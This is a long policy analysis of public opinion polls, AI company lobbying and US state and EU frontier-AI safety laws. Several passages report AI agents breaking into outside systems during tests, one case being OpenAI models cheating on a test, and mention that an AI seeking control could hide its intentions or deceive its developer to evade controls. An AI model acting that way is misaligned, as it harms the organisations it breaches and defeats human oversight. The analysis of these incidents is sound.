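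Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* proposes acting in advance only against dangers that would give no warning before it was too late. An AI planning to take control would hide its intentions, so waiting for the first incident could be fatal. Criminals who use open models for hacking would cause smaller disasters first, and governments could respond to those. But a response could restrict only later releases, because the criminals would keep the model they already had.

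## Does public fear drive AI rules?

Many Americans fear AI, but that alone doesn't show that public fear drives AI rules. Lawmakers also have to act because of that fear, and it has to be the kind of fear that leads to rules about AI models. Someone worried that AI will raise her electricity bill may want a law about power lines instead.

### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explained how fear can reinforce itself until it changes the law. They began with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Vivid reports of a danger make it seem more likely, so people talk about it more, which makes it seem more likely still.

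Two social processes drive this cascade. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt the beliefs that others seem to hold. If five neighbors fear AI because they all read the same article, a sixth may mistake their shared fear for five separate reasons to worry. In a reputational cascade, people repeat the dominant opinion to win approval, whatever they privately think. A senator who doubts that AI is dangerous might introduce a bill to avoid looking careless, and a rival might then offer a stricter one.

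Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs," and say they can work anywhere, including in business, where companies that want limits on lawsuits publicize unusually large damages awards. Marc Andreessen, who predicted in 2023 that the bootleggers would win, calls the availability cascade the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. Andreessen's *Availability Cascades* opens with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep the public alarmed with mostly imaginary hobgoblins. Kuran and Sunstein are more balanced. They think such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and that it can be rational for people with little information to learn from others.

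A cascade and a reasonable response to evidence both produce rising concern and new laws, so we need other ways to tell them apart. In a cascade, the reports mostly repeat each other, and ten articles about one break-in are much weaker evidence than ten break-ins. Kuran and Sunstein note that people with good information of their own may not be swayed, so in a cascade experts should be calmer than the public. A reasonable public should become less worried if the predicted harm doesn't happen.

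Fear of AI isn't a pure cascade. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each intruded on other organizations' systems, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Some of the best-informed people are among the most worried. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in September that models notice so much about their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them."

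But cascades can also spread within one profession or group of activists. AI researchers work at a few companies and read each other's posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers. Some public fear also goes well beyond the evidence. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought it "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity. The break-ins are good evidence that companies can lose control of their models during tests, but they don't justify near-certainty about extinction.

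### What people say about the pace of AI

Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026:

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
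| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow work on powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated," keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% stop or slow down |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Should companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% stop or slow down |
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 59% too quickly |

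Wording greatly affects how many people say they want to stop or slow AI development. Quinnipiac and CBS polled about a week apart, but Quinnipiac found 22 points more support for stopping or slowing down. Its question gave people a reason to slow down and a point at which development could resume, while the CBS question gave neither. Only 41% of Republicans in the CBS poll wanted to stop or slow down, but 59% of those in the Economist poll thought AI was advancing too quickly, which isn't the same as wanting companies to slow it down.

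A poll released at the start of December by Transformer, an AI policy publication, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Support for a slowdown is less certain when a question mentions that China could get ahead. In one September survey, 60% wanted to slow down for safety "even if that means China gets ahead of us." But Politico's respondents were divided on whether to accept that risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). A poll's sponsor can also choose which fear to ask about. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, a technology industry group, found that 69% of voters were concerned about other countries moving faster on AI.

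For its report *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February about AI's impact over the next 20 years. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 40% expected a negative impact on society and 16% a positive one. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative impact and 23% a positive one. Almost half had used a chatbot, up from a third in 2024, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the worry. In a newer Pew survey of 3,488 adults, from June 22 to 28, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned.

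People can also want rules without being especially afraid. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults in February and March whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-five percent said too little, as did 57% of people with equally positive and negative views of AI and even 43% of those with very positive views. The figure was 83% among people with very negative views, so fear increases the demand for regulation but isn't its only source. People who want regulation may still not trust the regulators. Two-thirds of Americans in Pew's February survey distrusted the government to regulate AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

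### Catastrophe, jobs, children and electricity bills

Public fear of AI covers several worries that call for different laws. Concern is high when pollsters ask directly about catastrophe. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about as many said the same about protecting workers.

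Everyday worries rank higher when people have to name their biggest concern. In a poll discussed in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. A legislator could respond to all three without regulating frontier models. Worry about children has led to lawsuits under existing law. In October, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT is harmful to minors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that they modeled their suits on an earlier consumer-protection case against Meta. These suits burden a very large company rather than small developers.

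Few people vote mainly on AI. In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) cite an October New York Times/Siena poll in which under 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue. A Reuters/Ipsos poll put AI at 3%. Hashim, Irwin and Ford argue that AI matters more through voters' worries about jobs, bills and corruption, and that a small group of intense voters can still decide a close race. Campaigns seem to agree. The House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races, focusing on tax breaks for data center developers. One Montana campaign, however, ran an ad in which a safety researcher warned of human extinction.

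### Which came first?

Public demand for regulation, the break-ins and the burst of bills came in roughly this order:

- September 2024: In a YouGov poll, 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points in a year. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from an advocacy group that favors regulation, cites this result.
- April 2025: 64% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI. A month later, Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from doing so.
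- January 2026: AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), although its importance had risen more than any other issue's in the past year.
- May 2026: President Trump was reportedly considering government review of models before release. Fortune (2026) described this as a response to growing public concern.
- July 2026: OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test.
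- July 30 to September 9: Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests, and later reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Meta acknowledged a similar breach.
- September 4: News broke that OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in May. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced a bill to ban superintelligence, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*.
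- September 10 to 15: A bipartisan Senate safety bill seemed only days away, according to Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill, which Solender (2026) covered in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
- September 29: The Senate talks had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.
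- October 9: Democrats had put forward many competing proposals, and the White House had set up a "Super Intelligence Force," according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.
- December 4: Congress had three serious proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. None had passed.

Most Americans wanted regulation well before the 2026 break-ins, and for a long time Congress did little about it. The break-ins don't seem to have changed opinion much. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% in the October Economist/YouGov poll said AI was moving too fast, the same share as in May, though the October figure covers only registered voters. In Annenberg's June and July survey, 68% said there was "too little" regulation, up three points from the winter, which is too small a change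 to mean much.

The break-ins, the executives' warnings and the approaching election therefore explain the bills of autumn 2026 better than a surge in fear does. Long-standing public concern may still have mattered by making it safer to support a bill once those events had put AI on the agenda.

Officials were also slow to compete for worried voters. As late as September 19, Wilkins (2026) argued in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* that neither party was willing to take advantage of public mistrust of AI companies. Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown that month as a "SICK conspiracy," and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus. The competition expected in a cascade appeared mainly in October, among Democrats who hoped to win control of Congress.

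A timeline can't prove that one of these events caused another. A break-in can alarm voters and lawmakers separately, so a bill that follows a worrying poll may not be a response to it. Legislators may spend months drafting a bill and introduce it when the news is favorable. The public may also hear of an incident long after it happened, as with the German website. Trump's interest in May in reviewing models might have come from public concern, as Fortune suggested, or from Claude Mythos Preview's results in hacking tests the month before. Drafting records, or a comparison of votes by legislators from more and less worried districts, would be much better evidence.

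### The data center votes

The clearest case of public anger producing rules concerns data centers rather than AI models. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Williams (2026) says in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* that the new rules include bans and temporary moratoriums on development.

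These rules directly burden the companies that build large data centers, which are mostly the biggest technology firms and their suppliers. A three-person company that adapts an open model doesn't build any. The capture story predicts the opposite, and Stigler's theory suggests why it didn't happen here. He thought voters would reject many favors to industry if they could decide on them directly, and in this case they could. Small developers may still pay more, because they rent computing power and a shortage would raise its price. But a local ban affects only one town, and a company can often build in another.

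Voters complained mostly about local issues. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, and notes that Black environmental organizers had been fighting these projects for years, so the opposition wasn't a sudden panic. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democrats in Texas campaigned against a data center sales tax exemption projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion.

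David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the advocacy group Evitable, disagrees. He argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that voters want a pause on AI itself. The polls on AI's pace give him some support, and election results can't show whether a voter feared extinction or a higher energy bill. But even people who liked AI had ample reason to oppose these projects. In the poll RealClearPolling discussed, only 12% would support a data center that raised monthly energy prices by $50.

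### Do companies stoke the fear?

Critics accuse AI companies of spreading fear to market their products, since a warning that a product could be dangerous also suggests that it is powerful, and to encourage rules that favor them. After Amodei and Altman called for slower development in September, David Sacks told them to slow down on their own, without demanding regulation first. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture." Senator Elizabeth Warren, who usually favors stricter regulation than Sacks, complained that Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while planning the largest stock offering in history.

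The companies have a motive, and the public listens to them. In a survey cited by Hashim and colleagues, 60% of voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers." The September warnings probably helped bring AI to the top of the agenda in Congress. But they can't have created the public's concern, because in January most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast.

The companies' handling of their own failures also fits the accusation poorly. According to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders knew about the German website for weeks before the public did and kept quiet, although a company trying to frighten people would have had reason to publicize it. Fear has also hurt the companies, since it contributes to lawsuits and may make data centers harder to build. And OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped fund a political group that opposes AI regulation, which someone trying to frighten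 voters into demanding regulation would be unlikely to do.

Some people who take the danger seriously make nearly the same demand as Sacks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI risks, wrote that Anthropic should lead by slowing down itself instead of waiting for others. If a company made a real sacrifice to do this, that would be strong evidence of sincerity. But a refusal doesn't prove bad faith, because a company that feared the technology might still think that stopping alone would give the lead to a less careful rival, and so ask for a rule that bound everyone. A company that wanted to hold back smaller competitors could make the same request.

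## What have the large AI companies asked lawmakers for?

If large AI companies use safety rules to hold back competitors, one would expect them to ask for rules that are stricter than the likely alternative and that burden others more than themselves. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing rule that would apply to everyone.

### Altman's license

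Altman told the senators he would create an agency that could license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and take the license away. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. IBM, the other company at the hearing, preferred to regulate risky uses of AI without a new agency, so Altman's proposal was the stricter one. It would have burdened OpenAI, Google and anyone trying to catch up with them. Altman said the law shouldn't slow down small companies, open-source projects or researchers working at a smaller scale, which would have spared a startup until it became good enough to compete with OpenAI.

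In Europe, however, OpenAI lobbied officials to soften the EU's AI Act, Time magazine reported in June 2023. It argued that general-purpose systems like its own shouldn't automatically count as high-risk. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous." If OpenAI had supported licensing to shut out competitors, it dropped the idea just as competition from cheap Chinese models gave it more reason to pursue it.

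### California's SB 1047

In 2024, the companies had to take positions on SB 1047, a strict California bill that had a real chance of passing. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and versions of them that cost more than $10 million to adapt. Developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

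OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI wrote that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should handle the subject. Meta objected that it would discourage open releases. Few startups could have reached these thresholds, so the rule would have applied mostly to the large companies. But it could have indirectly hurt startups that built on Meta's free models, because Meta might have stopped publishing them.

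Anthropic wanted a weaker version of the bill, while its larger competitors wanted no bill at all. In July 2024 it asked the legislature to drop a proposed new agency and greatly reduce the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. The legislature adopted several of Anthropic's suggestions, and in August the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Dario Amodei gave his account of these events in a post on December 7, 2026, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He says he concluded early that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that Anthropic wasn't yet large enough to count. He wrote several alternative designs for the bill himself and tried to talk the other companies out of opposing it, but they decided that even the amended bill was too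 strict. He also describes an investor making extreme, mafia-like threats to get Anthropic to oppose it outright.

Amodei has an obvious interest in how people remember this. Anthropic's public letters fit his account, and Governor Gavin Newsom did veto the bill, but Amodei is the only source for the parts about private conversations.

### OpenAI and Chinese models

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as state-subsidized and state-controlled, and recommended that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. OpenAI didn't make clear whether the ban would cover only DeepSeek's online service or also its open weights running on an American company's servers. The privacy argument is much stronger for the online service, which sends users'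 data to China.

Of the company requests in this record, OpenAI's request for a ban best fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. The ban would have burdened DeepSeek and the businesses that wanted a cheaper alternative, without burdening OpenAI. But the request drew on fear of China rather than of AI, and in the same document OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws.

Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that Republicans in Congress proposed two months later. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he argued AI was moving too fast for a freeze that long and asked for a national transparency standard instead. Critics quoted by Reason thought he was understating what the states were proposing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that the leading state proposals included audits, liability and in some cases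 criminal penalties.

### SB 53 and Sacks's accusation

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to disclose their safety practices. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI didn't endorse it, and asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had joined a similar European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have spared OpenAI a separate set of state duties.

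According to two accounts, tech companies' influence weakened the bill before it became law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the change to lobbying by the tech industry. Amodei says Anthropic had supplied a stronger draft, but the bill's author had to compromise until a second large AI company would at least stay neutral.

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He was responding to Jack Clark's essay about his fear of AI, and he blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy," which he said was hurting startups. Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with annual revenue under $500 million from SB 53's main requirements. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming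 them would make no sense.

The exemption is a good answer to the accusation about startups. The fact that startups are customers is weaker evidence, because a company can value most startups as customers and still want to stop the few that might compete with it.

Sacks was right that Anthropic promotes state regulation, and Amodei now says so himself. In his December post, he credits the passage of SB 53 with letting Anthropic push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and claims a key role in Illinois's law. Anthropic's requests have also moved away from the revenue threshold that protected it from Sacks's criticism. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a compute threshold, a requirement that could eventually cover small companies too.

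### New York and Illinois

The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned releasing any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version without that ban. According to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, she also reduced the fines and gave companies longer to report incidents. Universities, some of which had partnerships with AI companies, took part in the campaign against the original bill. Amodei lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass.

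OpenAI and Anthropic initially backed competing bills in Illinois, Fortune (2026) reported in April. OpenAI supported SB 3444, under which frontier developers wouldn't have been liable for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI was asking for weaker rules, which would have left the people harmed to bear the losses. But the shield wouldn't have favored incumbents over other frontier developers, because a smaller company would have even more trouble paying for a catastrophe.

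Both companies then supported a different bill, SB 315, which requires annual outside audits (Terms.Law, 2026). OpenAI's support is evidence that it will accept a real legal duty. By August, OpenAI was also citing the Illinois law to argue against a stricter one in Massachusetts.

### Two versions of a Massachusetts bill

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts safety bill. The version Anthropic endorsed required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports on the results, and let the state attorney general seek civil penalties from companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a later version without these provisions, Axios reported.

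Anthropic also tried to build support for regulation in Massachusetts. It sponsored a poll of 1,264 registered voters, MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), released on July 20. On July 24, the state Senate passed a $575 million economic development package that included AI rules, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The rules went further than the version Anthropic had first endorsed, with independent reviews at least every 120 days, but the state couldn't use the findings to stop a company from developing AI.

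Anthropic called the Massachusetts Senate's proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." OpenAI said the proposal's reviews would delay models that defenders need against cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also disagreed with Anthropic.

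The rule would have applied to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic. Six reviews in two years would cost more than the two audits Illinois requires, but a company with quarterly revenue of billions can easily afford either. Delays would matter more than the expense. If each review held up a release by a few weeks, a laboratory that releases models often would lose more than one that releases them rarely. A company that already ran similar tests would also have less to change. Anthropic could gain a little from these differences over OpenAI and Google, but those are not the small competitors Sacks's accusation refers to.

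Anthropic employees gave money to Massachusetts politicians while the bill was pending. In August, they gave House Speaker Ron Mariano nearly $10,000 and House Ways and Means chair Aaron Michlewitz about $9,000, according to NewBostonPost's *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000* (2026). Michlewitz was by then one of six legislators negotiating the final text. By late October, employees had given over $64,000 to state campaigns (Beale, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, 2026). The donations came from individuals, and the bill had not become law. The House version had no AI rules, and negotiators still had no agreement as of December 6 (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026). The bill dies if they don't finish by January 5.

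### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Three months after praising Massachusetts's rules, Anthropic was circulating draft federal legislation that would probably have overridden them. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026. The draft addressed many of the same issues as the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, but was weaker on the points critics cared about most.

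The draft required independent evaluators to assess frontier developers' models and practices. An evaluator had to register with the Commerce Department but didn't need a license. Its client could pay for the work as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk had 72 hours to tell the department.

Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would have made it difficult to block a model. Only the Commerce Department could have suspended one, and it would have had to petition a federal court, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). It would also have needed to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

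The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws that Anthropic had supported. It would have left child-safety and civil-rights laws in place.

Safety advocates were furious. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, observed that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

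Hashim also objected that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counted as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law whenever the rules became outdated. He said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft put an existing company proposal into legislative language for a few congressional offices and wasn't everything Anthropic wanted. He said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the rest of his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He defended the court requirement as protection against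 abuse, though he agreed that the standard of proof shouldn't be so high that the government never used the power. He noted that the damage thresholds came from California law.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought this missed the main problem. He argued that courts can weigh costs and benefits for ordinary industrial hazards, but a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop it before arguing the case.

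In his December post, as translated by 凤凰网, Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes: the text looked too much like a complete bill, and its preemption clause was too broad. He said he hadn't read the text because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. But he defended court review. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may never develop a careful procedure and may end up approving too much, whereas one that must justify itself in court has to be rigorous.

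That may be true of some agencies, but a demanding court standard could also discourage officials from bringing a case. His argument also doesn't explain the draft's use of unlicensed evaluators. In June, Amodei had written that if private organizations tested models, the government should authorize them, inspect them and hold them to standards. The draft was weaker than his essay on this point, even though he now says Anthropic has always advocated exactly what it published.

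The draft fits the view that companies weaken regulation much better than the view that they use it to exclude competitors. Competitors would also benefit from cheap audits and from rules that make models hard to block. Hashim thought Anthropic was protecting itself from an executive branch that had already targeted it. That would explain the court requirement and the ban on action by other agencies, but not the lax rules for evaluators.

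Amodei's latest requests are stricter. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that on November 30 he published five principles for legislation and warned against trusting big tech to regulate itself. The principles include giving evaluators access similar to an employee's and requiring waiting periods that would slow the use of AI to build better AI. A week later he promised that Anthropic would support federal preemption mainly as a floor, which would let states pass stronger laws.

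### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI reported $260,000 in federal lobbying expenses for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic's spending grew over the same years from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to slightly over $3 million. Meta spent far more, about $26 million in 2025, though that covered every issue it lobbies on. Companies have to list the bills they lobbied on but not whether they supported or opposed them.

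Election spending has a clearer direction. Leading the Future, a political group that favors light national rules over state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The New York Times reported that Meta had put $65 million into its own groups for state elections by February 2026. On the other side, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

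Early in the campaign, Leading the Future and Meta's groups had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic had given. The theory of capture predicts opposition to regulation from Andreessen's firm, which invests in startups, but not from Meta or Brockman. If large AI companies thought strict rules would protect them, we would expect more of their money to go to candidates who support such rules.

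### Reading the record

| Request | Compared with the main alternative | Who would have borne the cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: license large models | Stricter | Large developers and those catching up |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta, 2024: reject SB 1047 | Weaker | Possible victims of an accident |
| Anthropic, 2024: amend SB 1047 | Weaker than the bill, stricter than no law | Large developers |
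| OpenAI, March 2025: ban some Chinese models | Stricter | Chinese developers and their customers |
| Anthropic, 2025: pass SB 53 | Stricter than no law | Large developers |
| OpenAI, April 2026: limit liability in Illinois | Weaker | Possible victims of an accident |
| Anthropic, July 2026: frequent tests in Massachusetts | Stricter | Large developers |
| OpenAI, July 2026: a bill without those tests | Weaker | Possible victims of an accident |
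| Anthropic, October 2026: federal draft | Weaker than the FRONTIER Act | States, which would lose powers, and possible victims |

The companies have usually asked for weaker rules than the main alternative, or opposed the rules altogether. Anthropic is a partial exception, especially at the state level. None of these requests would have put heavy direct costs on small American developers, and several explicitly exempted them. The requests that best fit the accusation of excluding competitors concern Chinese companies. OpenAI proposed a ban, and Anthropic has campaigned for chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Small American firms could still lose from these measures, because many build on Chinese open models.

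The companies' motives are harder to establish, because each company would behave in much the same way whichever motive it had. Anthropic might support strict state laws because its leaders fear the technology, because a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff, or because it already does much of what the laws require. OpenAI might oppose the same laws because they would cost it money or because it thinks they would delay useful defenses.

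The record is also mostly limited to what companies chose to make public. Amodei says that Anthropic does most of its policy work in private, and its competitors probably do too. The leaked draft is a rare example of a private request, and in it the company asked for less than its chief executive had in public four months earlier. One document isn't enough to show that this is typical, but it is a good reason to give a company's public endorsements less weight than the text it hands to legislators.

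## Whom do the AI safety laws in force bind?

The four main AI safety laws bind companies that train very large models, and they require little or nothing of people who download, adapt or host those models. Two of the laws were in force in early December 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them since August 2026. New York's RAISE Act starts on January 1, 2027. Most of the Illinois law starts the same day, but its requirements for safety frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm.

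The New York, California and Illinois laws are similar. Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE while objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that later amendments brought it into line with California's law. The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois closely followed both. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

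| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | About 10^23 for basic duties, over 10^25 for the full set |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay," above 10^25 |
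| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | Not required by the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt from some basic duties up to 10^25 |

### Light duties and heavy duties in the states

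AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. This status alone brings only light duties. The company must publish a short report with each new frontier model, including facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect safety staff who report dangers.

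The heavier duties apply to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also makes these large developers disclose their owners and share the cost of running the office that supervises them, and Illinois does the same.

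All three laws reserve their main fines for large developers. A smaller frontier developer in California that doesn't publish its report breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed a threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups," along with annual audits from 2030. The final law raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped the audits.

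None of the state laws specifies how safe a model must be. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. According to SB 53, the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the strictest failed. The leading laboratories therefore had little to change. This is consistent with a former congressional staffer's suspicion, reported by Wei and colleagues, that large companies want the law to require what they already do. But smaller competitors don't have to match these practices until their revenue reaches $500 million.

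The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage, and a stolen or uncontrolled model that causes death or injury. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which did much to put AI safety on the agenda in Congress, may not have counted as an incident under the one state law in force. It apparently caused neither kind of harm, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

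### Audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first state AI law to require independent auditors. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following the company's own framework, and the company must publish a redacted report within 30 days. The company pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. A careful auditor could still approve a company that followed a weak framework exactly.

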